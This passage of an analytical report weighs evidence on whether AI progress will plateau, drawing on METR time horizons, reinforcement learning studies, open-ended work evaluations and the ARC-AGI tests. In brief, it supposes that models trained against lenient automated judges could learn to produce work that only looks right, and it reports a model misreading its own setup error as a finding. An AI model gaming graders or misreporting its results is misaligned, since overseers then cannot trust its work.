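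Opus 4.6's 12-hour result did not exceed the forecast, but it came only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and already accounted for more than half of the doublings she expected in the whole year. On 5 March she called her predictions much too conservative and guessed that the figure would be over 100 hours. She did not take the 12 hours literally. The suite had only 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. By November, GPT-6 Astra had raised the record to a working week, about the top of her original range.

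Cotra assumed that the trend would continue and even allowed for some acceleration, while Ge and colleagues assumed that it would bend into an S-curve. They worked within a month of each other from much the same measurements, and the next model made both forecasts look too cautious. That both erred in the same direction is little reason to trust extrapolation, because the comparison rests on one model, and a weak successor would have made the S-curve look accurate.

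### Whether an hour is always the same size

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that the time horizon measures capability in equal units. One degree on a thermometer means the same change in temperature anywhere on the scale, but nobody has shown that any measure of AI capability works that way. Ten points on a test may be easy to gain in the middle of the range and very hard to gain near the top. A given gap in Elo ratings always means the same chance of winning a comparison, but a model that wins nearly every programming comparison isn't necessarily hundreds of times better at programming.

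Treating hours as equal units leads to odd conclusions. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours and Opus 4.6 about twelve, so the seven-hour step between them would be a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. It seems more natural to count doublings, which turns the exponential into a straight line, with the same gain every few months.

Doublings might be the better unit because the time a person needs may rise exponentially with a task's difficulty, so that each equal step in difficulty doubles the time. If a test had ten groups of tasks, lasting 1, 2, 4 minutes and so on up to 512, and models mastered one more group every four months, their scores would rise in a straight line, by ten points each time, while their time horizons grew exponentially. Both descriptions would be correct, and the results would not establish either as the true measure of capability.

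The choice of unit also affects claims about slowing down. On a scale of hours, a logistic curve gets steeper until its midpoint and flatter after it. Plotted in doublings, the same curve gets flatter from the start, so it has no such turning point. A midpoint in June 2025 was therefore a claim about hours, not about capability in general.

In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that doublings of task length are not equal steps in difficulty. METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian replaced this assumption with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Difficulty for AI rose steadily with the logarithm of human time over most of the range, but hardly rose between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from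 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their curve also predicted success better than METR's on held-out data.

This correction gives little support to the ceiling view. The best models crossed the easy stretch between GPT-4, which had a horizon of about four minutes in March 2023, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of 59 minutes in February 2025. Over those two years the horizon doubled about every six months. Over the next year, up to Opus 4.6, it doubled about every three months, on a part of the scale where each doubling is harder. If anything, the chart overstates the progress of 2023 and 2024 and understates later progress. Nguyen and Fithian say explicitly that they do not challenge the exponential growth that METR observed.

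Task length may stop being a meaningful measure for very long projects. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, because they are separate pieces of work. Cotra suspects that year-long software projects are largely similar, made up of jobs of a few weeks each that a team could divide among its members. If so, agents that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might make steady progress on projects of almost any size, and their measured time horizon could rise sharply without a comparable gain in ability. She doubts that this would fully work, because dividing up a six-month project so cleanly could itself be a two-month task.

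### Hours at METR and hours at work

Another criticism accepts the unit but questions how far the results carry over to ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the METR trend with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use models. Because METR had not measured the latest models, he estimated their horizons from Epoch AI's capabilities index. At 80% reliability, his estimates were 33 times as long as the same models' horizons on OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. He estimated a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model on 1 September 2026, compared with about 12 minutes from OpenAI's data.

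Some of this gap was predictable. METR warns on its page that its tasks are cleaner than paid work and that horizons could differ between fields by several orders of magnitude. An 80% horizon is also very sensitive to tasks that nobody could complete. If a fifth of the requests at a company are impossible as stated, even a perfect worker completes only 80% of them, and a model that makes a single avoidable mistake falls below 80% at every task length.

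The size of the gap does not directly show whether progress will plateau, because horizons can grow just as fast from a lower starting point. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields, though their horizons were very different. Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, which is more relevant. If that continued for a year or two while horizons on METR's tasks kept doubling, it would be good evidence of a domain ceiling. But four months is a short period, and people tend to hand over harder work as models improve, which would hold the internal horizon down.

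### Which claims about a plateau survive

The problem with units does not affect claims that depend only on the order of the results, because these do not require knowing how far apart the levels are. Examples are that a model has passed a given level, or that new models still beat old ones. Claims about curvature, such as "exponential", "slowing" or "past the midpoint", apply only to the scale used to draw the curve.

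| Claim | Does it depend on the units? | Where it stands in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models cannot get beyond about four hours on METR's kind of task | No | Refuted in February 2026 |
| New models have stopped beating old ones on these tasks | No | Contradicted by the November update |
| Progress passed its midpoint in June 2025 | Yes | Wrong in hours, and undefined for capability in general |
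| AI capability is growing exponentially | Yes | Supported for hours on METR's tasks only |
| Models will level off somewhere above a working week | No | Open |
| Models will level off sooner on messier work | No, if the work is specified | Open, with some early evidence from company data |

Most supporters of a general plateau would now have to defend the claim in the fifth row. The smoothness of the curve so far is barely evidence against that claim, but each new level that models pass is modest evidence against it. Suppose someone gave a 50% probability to there being no ceiling and spread the other 50% equally over ceilings at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 hours. A model with a horizon of 40 hours would rule out the first five of those ten ceilings and raise the probability of no ceiling from 50% to 67%. If the same person had spread the 50% over twenty ceilings, each double the last,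 the probability would have risen only to 57%.

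## What produced the gains and whether they extend to work that is hard to check

Whether a benchmark gain extends to other kinds of work depends on what produced it. If a model improved because its developer trained it on thousands of automatically graded tasks, it may not have improved at work that can't be graded that way.

### Six ways to raise a score

Developers have at least six ways to raise a model's score, and a new release usually combines several of them.

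| Source of the gain | What it would imply about a ceiling |
|---|---|
| Larger pretraining | Next-token training still has room to improve, though each step may cost more than the last |
| Better algorithms | Any cost ceiling is moving, because the same computing power buys more ability |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | There is no ceiling below the new score for that kind of work, but there may be one where scoring attempts is slow or expensive |
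| More computation per answer | The limit is partly a matter of price, and gains end when longer runs stop being worth paying for |
| Better scaffolds | Some earlier failures came from the software around the model |
| Training aimed at the test | Very little, except for tasks close to those in the test |

Nobody can divide a gain neatly among these sources, because they interact. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A mixture-of-experts network, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary network in a small training run and 4 times as efficient in a run 100,000 times larger. A developer who changed the design before enlarging the run would credit the new design with a 10% gain, while one who enlarged the run first would credit it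 with a fourfold gain, although both would end up with the same model.

### Pretraining and algorithms

In November 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. This loss can be computed before reinforcement learning starts, so it reflects only pretraining. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) noted that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concluded that nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came after pretraining, except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and was much lower by GPT-6.2.

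GPT-5.2 Pro dates from the end of the flat stretch, and experts preferred its work to a professional's in 60% of comparisons on GDPval. If the loss figures are right, OpenAI reached that level with a base model that was little better than GPT-4 at predicting text. In that case, most of the improvement must have come from reinforcement learning, written reasoning and the other additions, so it is not evidence against a ceiling on what next-token training alone can achieve.

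The loss figures may not be comparable across models. OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary, so each token tends to cover more text and is harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, a better model could have shown the same loss as a worse one. Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to measure with. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the pattern.

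The renewed fall in loss fits poorly with the two-part model of Ge and colleagues, in which the base model's contribution passed its midpoint in November 2024 and then kept flattening. A component that stalls for years and then improves quickly is not following a single S-curve. The comparison is loose, though, because loss and time horizons are different quantities.

In response, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, and it also falls over time. He wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set records, took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. Public estimates had typically been too high. He still called computing power "perhaps the most important resource"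 for AI research, which is compatible with his claim about algorithms because researchers need a lot of computing power for the experiments that lead to better ones.

Kaplan's account weakens any argument for a cost ceiling that assumes developers can improve models only by spending much more on each training run. It is less informative about work that is hard to check, because a better reinforcement learning method also counts as an algorithmic improvement, and a method that works only with a checker would not help with tasks that lack one.

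### Acceleration in programming and mathematics

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) examined four measures of progress: Epoch AI's own index combining many benchmarks, METR's time horizons on a logarithmic scale, an index of mathematics tests, and an index based on WeirdML V2, in which models write code for machine learning problems. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each record and checked how well each curve predicted the following six months.

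Progress on the first three measures had sped up. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions. Reasoning models started from a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI pointed out that all three measures concentrate on programming and mathematics, where a program can verify answers, and that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks without such verification.

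On WeirdML, a single straight line fitted best, with no acceleration, even though a program scores this benchmark too. Models get five attempts to submit working code and have no outside tools. Epoch AI said this setup had not been the focus of recent reinforcement learning. Automatic scoring may therefore only make a speed-up possible, and developers may still have to train models on something similar before it happens. However, the WeirdML record covers only about a year before reasoning models appeared, so the analysis could easily have missed a change.

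The report could not separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of longer answers, because both arrived within a few months of each other. In OpenAI's computer-use results, GPT-6 Astra scored higher than its predecessor in about half the time, so not every gain comes from letting a model run longer.

### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Reinforcement learning could teach a model to do new things, or it could make the model do reliably what it already did occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, tried to tell these apart with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. For a problem that the model solves with probability p on each attempt,

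pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of 80 problems out of 100, and no chance on the other 20. After reinforcement learning, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60 of the 100 and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt at each problem, the base model solves 4 on average and the trained model 54. With a hundred attempts at each, the base model solves almost 80 and the trained model only 60.

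Yue and colleagues found this kind of crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them when both had many. The researchers concluded that the training methods of the time made models more efficient at finding solutions the base models could already find. By contrast, training a model on a stronger model's answers extended what it could solve.

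Two later papers disputed this conclusion. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer than usual and on more varied tasks. It learned to solve some problems that the starting model failed no matter how many attempts it had. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) objected to pass@k itself, because a model that guesses often enough will sometimes reach the right answer by bad reasoning. When they required the reasoning to be right as well as the answer, the base model's advantage at high k disappeared.

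All three studies used small models, so it is unclear how well they describe the much larger training runs of 2026. But even if Yue and colleagues were right about single problems, the limit might not apply to long jobs, because making existing skills reliable can produce what is in practice a new ability. If a job has ten steps, and the base model gets each one right 5% of the time and the trained model 90% of the time, the trained model finishes the job in about 35% of attempts. The base model finishes it about once in 10 trillion attempts.

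Reliability matters even more where there is no checker. If only one of a hundred legal memos is sound and nobody can easily tell which, the sound one is nearly worthless. A model that gets the memo right on the first try is useful, even if its base model could also have produced a sound one in a hundred tries.

### Whether those gains will slow

*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, bases its forecast on how computing power is allocated. It attributes the faster progress since 2024 largely to reinforcement learning growing from a small share of training. A small share can grow several times over while using little of the total computing budget, but once it becomes a large share, the total budget limits its growth.

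This can happen abruptly. Suppose pretraining uses 100 units of computing power and reinforcement learning uses 1. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning raises the total from 101 to 110, or 9%. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, or 82%, and a third raises it to 1,100, which is 5.5 times the previous total. The post cites an estimate that computing power for training has historically grown three- or fourfold a year. At that rate, once reinforcement learning uses most of the computing power, each further tenfold increase takes about two years.

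If this argument is right, growth will slow but not plateau. The post's author expected the doubling time of METR's horizons to return to about seven months in 2026 or 2027. By then, two years of faster growth would have made the horizons roughly ten times as long as they would otherwise have been. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, also thinks that reinforcement learning made progress easier for a while, so part of the recent speed-up did not need extra research effort.

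In 2025, reinforcement learning already seemed to be yielding less than some people had hoped. Greenblatt had thought that scaling it up might bring eight-hour horizons by that August, but GPT-5's was 2 hours 17 minutes. He noted that large increases in reinforcement learning had not produced any very large jumps. However, METR's trend in November 2026 was still close to the fast rate. Reinforcement learning may still have had room to grow, or better pretraining may have taken over, since OpenAI's loss started falling again about when the post expected a slowdown.

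### The same work with and without an answer key

An automatic checker can also pass work that a person would send back. In *Research Update* (2025), METR gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet real tasks from large open-source projects, with instructions that the researchers had judged clear enough to follow without private knowledge. The agent's code passed the automatic tests 38% of the time, but the researchers judged none of the passing code they reviewed ready to add to the projects, because of problems such as missing tests and poor code quality.

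Today's models are far better, but a similar difference remains. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, describes a study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. When progress was easy to verify, as in rebuilding an existing program or finding security flaws, agents completed projects that would take experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at tasks that required strategic judgement or understanding what an opponent would do.

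A model can fail at judgement even when it is good at carrying out a plan. METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5 that June and found that it solved some software tasks that no public model METR had previously tested could solve. But on a more open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. A program could have calculated those measures correctly without detecting that they were poor choices.

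Training helps less with this kind of work partly because experts need so long to mark it. If each attempt took an hour to mark, 100,000 attempts would take one expert about 50 years of full-time work. A second model could do the marking, but the automated judge that the Center for AI Safety built for freelance projects passed far more of the newer models' work than people did. A model trained against such a judge might learn to produce work that only looks right, such as attractive pictures of a bathroom whose 3D file is misshapen.

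### Epoch AI's own work

In Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's work, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra shared the top score of 65% in October 2026. The 11 tasks included coding, data analysis, graphic design and research planning. The models had to gather context and use tools, as employees do, and graders held them to the same standards as employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand over the task. Hong and colleagues reported that staff would have rejected or revised every piece of work.

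Some of the failures were errors of judgement about what mattered. In a pilot experiment, Astra set the limit on output tokens too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1, given many examples of Epoch AI's style, produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while a human designer made a clean, simple one. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that required judgement.

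Newer models did not change this conclusion. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's general index, and none met the standard for an employee.

However, an all-or-nothing standard can hide a lot of progress. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each independently with the same probability.

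| Chance of meeting each requirement | Chance of meeting all 20 |
|---|---|
| 65% | 0.02% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 97% | 54% |
| 99% | 82% |

A model could improve from 65% to 90% on individual requirements and still fail nearly every task. Someone who counted only acceptable deliverables would see almost no progress, followed by a sudden rise. The requirements in a real task are neither independent nor equally hard, and Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier ones first. If so, the last third of the rubric might take much longer to meet than the first two thirds. The November result is consistent with either a permanent limit on judgement or steady improvement that has not yet reached the threshold.

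### METR's judgement tasks

METR's November update, which extended the time-horizon trend, also included tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, METR's researchers scored evaluations of AI systems that models had designed and considered none of them useful, and models rated philosophical arguments less well than people did.

According to the same report, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the statement that none was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR's researchers need in practice. Faisal words that statement a little differently, saying that none of the designs was good enough for METR to use. A competent design that needs too much rework could be borderline above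 the bar and still not good enough to use.

Moving from clearly below the bar to slightly above it in a year is progress on a task that no program can grade, whatever the bar's exact meaning. This is evidence against the idea that models cannot improve at all without an automatic checker. It does not show how fast they are improving, because there are few such tasks and most of the human times in the new suite are estimates. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify work to remain difficult to establish.

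Philosophical arguments, like legal memos, are fairly predictable as prose, but no program can check them. One of the five tasks in METR's September evaluation of Opus 5.5 used a data set of rated conceptual arguments (METR, 2026). The models' weakness at rating arguments fits the theory that checkability matters more than predictability, though a single task is weak evidence.

### What OpenAI's researchers delegate

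A company's records of how its own staff use AI avoid some of the problems of benchmarks, because the staff choose tasks they need done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under a person's direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decided which ideas to pursue.

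OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026), a second post with the same main title, estimated how often agents finished delegated tasks without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for tasks of two lengths.

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

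By October, agents were more successful on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had been in March on tasks half as long. But the pace of improvement seems to depend heavily on the level of reliability required. METR's formula relating success rate to task length has two unknowns, so two points determine it. With 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the bands, the 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to 2 hours 13 minutes in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16.

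This calculation is rough, and the 80% figures lie well outside the range of the data, but it may explain why Naam, who used 80% reliability, found such slow growth inside OpenAI. The agents have become much more likely to finish long tasks, but their reliability on short ones has improved much less. Some short requests may be unclear or impossible, or models may still make occasional errors of judgement on tasks of any length. These two explanations have opposite implications for a ceiling. Success rates aren't enough to distinguish them, so reviewers would have to examine the failed tasks and decide which ones a good colleague could have completed.

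Success also varied greatly by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. Engineers can fairly easily test whether such code works and measure its speed, so the low figure suggests that models do not do well on everything a machine can check. Serving code may involve longer tasks, or depend on details of OpenAI's systems that a newcomer would not know.

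These gains are expensive. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that some researchers used up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day. At that price, an agent that often needs human help might cost more than a colleague, so progress could reach an economic limit before a technical one.

Changes in the work employees give to agents also make the months harder to compare. The figures understate the improvement if employees hand over harder work as models improve, but overstate it if employees learn which requests agents can handle. OpenAI could settle this by saving a sample of the March requests and running later models on them.

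### Choosing experiments

Deciding which experiment to run next seems to need judgement. Researchers often call this skill "taste", and nobody can mark a single choice as right or wrong when it is made. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested it on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Either the model or a person designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, but the same coding agent ran the experiments in both cases so that differences in programming skill would not affect the result.

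Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts and compared Claude Opus 5.5 with the best human attempt on each task. The model used computing power for experiments 2.3 times as efficiently. Models' efficiency on this test had doubled about every three months since December 2025. If that pace was steady, models first matched the best human attempts between three and four months before Opus 5.5's result.

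TasteVal is the strongest evidence here against a ceiling on judgement in general. Better execution does not easily explain the result, since the coding agent was the same. The comparison with the best attempts was also demanding. But the researchers could compare the tasks' outcomes, even though they could not mark each choice along the way. In METR's evaluation-design task, by contrast, the only standard was whether experienced researchers thought a design was useful.

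Work can be hard to check in two ways. Sometimes each step is hard to judge but the result is measurable. A developer can then reward a whole series of choices if it eventually leads to a measurable improvement, just as reinforcement learning rewards the steps that lead to a correct proof. TasteVal suggests that models can become very good at such work. In other cases, the result itself is a matter of opinion or takes years to appear, and there is much less evidence of progress.

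A person choosing a research direction may be able to measure whether an experiment reduced a model's error rate, but nobody can measure in the same week whether the error rate was worth reducing. Mythos 5's poor choice of success measures was a failure in the kind of judgment that can't be checked quickly, so it is consistent with later models doing well on TasteVal.

### A ceiling or a lag

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep growing quickly, and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they argue that rapid progress on tasks with clear answers is a poor guide to progress on open-ended ones, and that human and organisational change will largely determine the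 pace of AI's effects.

The gap between what models can do on checkable tasks and on open-ended ones can grow even if progress on open-ended tasks does not plateau. Suppose a model can do checkable tasks that take a person 40 hours but open-ended tasks that take only five, and the length of the checkable tasks it can do doubles every four months. The table uses invented numbers to show three possible futures for open-ended work.

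| Length of task, in hours | Now | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable work | 40 | 320 | 2,560 |
| Open-ended work, always 12 months behind | 5 | 40 | 320 |
| Open-ended work, doubling every eight months | 5 | 14 | 40 |
| Open-ended work, levelling off at 10 hours | 5 | 9 | 10 |

The gap in hours grows in all three cases. In the first, open-ended work stays 12 months behind, so the gap is only a delay. In the second, the delay grows to 18 months after one year and 24 after two, but models still eventually pass any given level. Only the third case has a ceiling, and it is hard to distinguish from the second for the first year because both start with the same percentage growth rate. An S-curve at half its maximum has half its original percentage growth rate.

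The results so far fit some kind of lag better than a ceiling below today's level. Models have improved at designing evaluations, at finishing work that OpenAI's researchers delegate and, most clearly, at choosing experiments. In each case they passed a level where someone could reasonably have expected them to stop. The evidence does not establish whether the lag is constant, and it is weak evidence on whether there is a ceiling somewhat above the present level, especially for work whose results nobody can measure.

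To get better data, testers could keep a set of open-ended tasks unchanged for several years. The same people, or people trained to the same standard, would mark work from new models, old models and professionals without knowing which was which. The set would include tasks that models had already mastered, since removing them would make the remaining tasks look like a limit on what models can do. Testers could then measure how many months pass between a model doing a checkable task and a later model doing an open-ended task of similar length.

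The number of tasks also matters. With five tasks, one extra success raises the score by 20 percentage points, so a year of steady progress might look like a plateau followed by a jump. But if there are 200 tasks and several experts each spend an hour marking each one, every new model would require many hundreds of hours of marking.

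## Observations that would separate the two views

Better data on open-ended work would help decide between the two views only if they predict different results. Suppose a language model has an 80% chance of passing some test by the end of 2028 if there is no ceiling, and a 10% chance if there is one. A pass would multiply the odds in favour of the continuation view by 8, and a failure would divide them by 4.5. If the chances were 80% and 70%, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.14, and a failure would divide them by only 1.5.

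Both sides also have to agree beforehand on a score, a deadline and the conditions of the test. Without a deadline, no failure can settle the question, because the next model might pass. Marcus and the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage made such an agreement at the end of 2024, when they bet on ten tasks. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had yet succeeded at any of them.

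### The ARC-AGI tests

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed the first ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns something new, rather than how much it already knows. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second, for example by making every blue block fall to the bottom. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only basic ideas such as objects, counting and symmetry, and the official test set is private, so memorised answers should not help.

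In Patel's *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, a podcast interview from June 2024, Chollet described language models as a big "interpolative memory" that fetches stored patterns and reapplies them. He doubted that one would score 80% on the puzzles within a year. If one did, he said, how it got there would matter, because a model trained on millions of similar puzzles would still be relying on memory. He said he would change his mind if he saw enough cases of a model adapting on the fly to something truly new to it.

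Six months later, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power. GPT-4o had scored 5%. OpenAI had trained o3 on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough and concluded that o3 had fixed the models' inability to recombine what they know when they meet a new task. But he thought o3 did this by searching through possible chains of thought, and he took its success as proof that making GPT-4 larger would not have worked. Whether his forecast failed therefore depends on whether o3 counts as the kind of language model he meant.

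ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with harder puzzles that take people about five minutes instead of 30 seconds. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) reported a best competition score of 24%. In December 2025 ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, and OpenAI later reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra.

The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, suspects that training on similar puzzles explains part of the rise. As evidence, its *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the puzzles' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. A forum thread, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, quotes Chollet describing such training to Fast Company as "preemptive brute forcing". He expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, at greater expense.

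ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten members of the public completed it on first sight. A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it takes compared with a person:

level score = (human actions / model's actions)²

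If a person needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 scores 25% and one that needs 100 scores 1%. At launch the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The foundation argued that models reason well only in fields where they have enough knowledge and an exact way to check answers. But Chollet had guessed in February that models would saturate the test in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if developers targeted it. A high score was therefore more likely on his view than the launch results suggested.

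In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* described three ways models failed: they saw what one action did but drew no general rule from it, they mistook the game for another one, or they won a level without learning how the game worked. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in July. The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score scandalous and treated it as a sign that AI still struggled with fluid intelligence. Astra scored 99.9% two months later.

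### How the set-up changed Astra's score

ARC Prize tested Astra in two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. In the standard one, only the notes that a model chooses to write in its replies carry over from turn to turn. OpenAI's own scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, including these:

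| Reasoning effort | Standard scaffold | OpenAI's scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Sol's 7.8% came from the standard scaffold, so the fair comparison between the two models is 62.7% against 7.8%, as TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out. TNW also reported that Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level with a scaffold built by Nvidia. Some of the earlier low scores may therefore have come from poor memory between turns rather than an inability to work out the games.

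OpenAI's scaffold uses features that any developer can use, and the company states that the changed settings do not target ARC-AGI-3. The 99.9% is therefore a reasonable result for the current programme as a whole, including its scaffolds. But the foundation had planned to keep special scaffolds out of its official results, and decided to publish both kinds of score only after testing Astra. Agreeing beforehand about memory would have avoided most of the argument.

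Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels when run in OpenAI's scaffold at maximum effort. ARC Prize had expected efficiency to still separate people from AI even when models solved the games, and it acknowledged that it had been wrong. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, or about $340 a game if the set still had its original 55 games. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

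### What people concluded from the result

ARC Prize called Astra a step change but did not claim that it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any human skill as efficiently as a person. It noted that the games have fixed rules and goals, unlike most of life. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026) reported that OpenAI announced an "AGI era", and that Chollet found progress twice as fast as he had expected and brought his own AGI forecast forward.

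Marcus, who had long wanted neural networks combined with explicit symbols, felt vindicated because Astra had written compact symbolic notes on each game, recording where objects were and what each control did. Marcus doubted that this ability would prove robust in open-ended tasks, and he may be right. But here a language model produced the symbols itself, as tokens, which supports his case for symbols and weakens the claim that models that write tokens cannot supply them.

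LeCun maintained his position in a September keynote, translated in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲* (2026). He still thought AI was far behind people and animals. He defined intelligence, much as Chollet does, by how quickly a system learns new tasks and how wide a range of them it can learn.

Astra's result is strong evidence against the claim that a model that writes tokens cannot work out an unfamiliar environment. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had ruled out training on similar games, but its assurance covers only the scaffold's settings. The result counts much less against LeCun's view, because a small grid where the same action always has the same effect is the kind of symbolic world where he now expects models to do well.

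### Rival systems with equal computation and data

Diffusion language models restore hidden tokens instead of writing from left to right. If writing or training from left to right causes a plateau, a diffusion model with the same data and computing power should eventually outperform an autoregressive one, by a margin that grows with scale. On the continuation view, autoregressive models should keep improving, whether or not another kind of model improves faster.

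When data are plentiful, diffusion models have needed far more computing power than autoregressive models to predict text equally well. Nie and colleagues found in 2025 that the most common type needed 16 times as much, and later studies found that other types needed 20 and 23 times as much. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) has since substantially lowered the figure of 16.

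A handicap of this kind could disappear at larger scales. *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which derives its scaling laws from models with 25 million to 570 million parameters, suggests that one type might eventually outscale autoregressive training. In that type, called uniform diffusion, the model learns to repair text in which random tokens have replaced some of the originals. But a slightly faster rate of improvement would not be enough in practice. Suppose the error falls in proportion to C⁻ᵃ for the autoregressive model and C⁻ᵇ for the diffusion model, where C is computing power, and the diffusion model starts out needing 16 times as much. The curves cross once computing power has grown by a factor of

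16^(b/(b − a))

If a is 0.05 and b is 0.06 (both invented), that is about 17 million. If b is 0.10, it is 256.

Diffusion models do better than autoregressive models when data are scarce. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on a billion different tokens, repeated 96 times. The smallest diffusion model beat autoregressive models of every size tested. A diffusion model can train on a ten-token sentence with its tokens hidden in 1,024 different combinations, but an autoregressive model has only the same ten next-token predictions to train on, so it learns less from repetition. This difference could matter a great deal as developers run out of new public text.

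LeCun's preferred alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An encoder turns a scene x into a list of numbers, Enc(x), which is meant to leave out unpredictable detail. A second network, the predictor, uses that list and a proposed action a to estimate the list for the later scene y. Training reduces the error

‖Pred(Enc(x), a) − Enc(y)‖²

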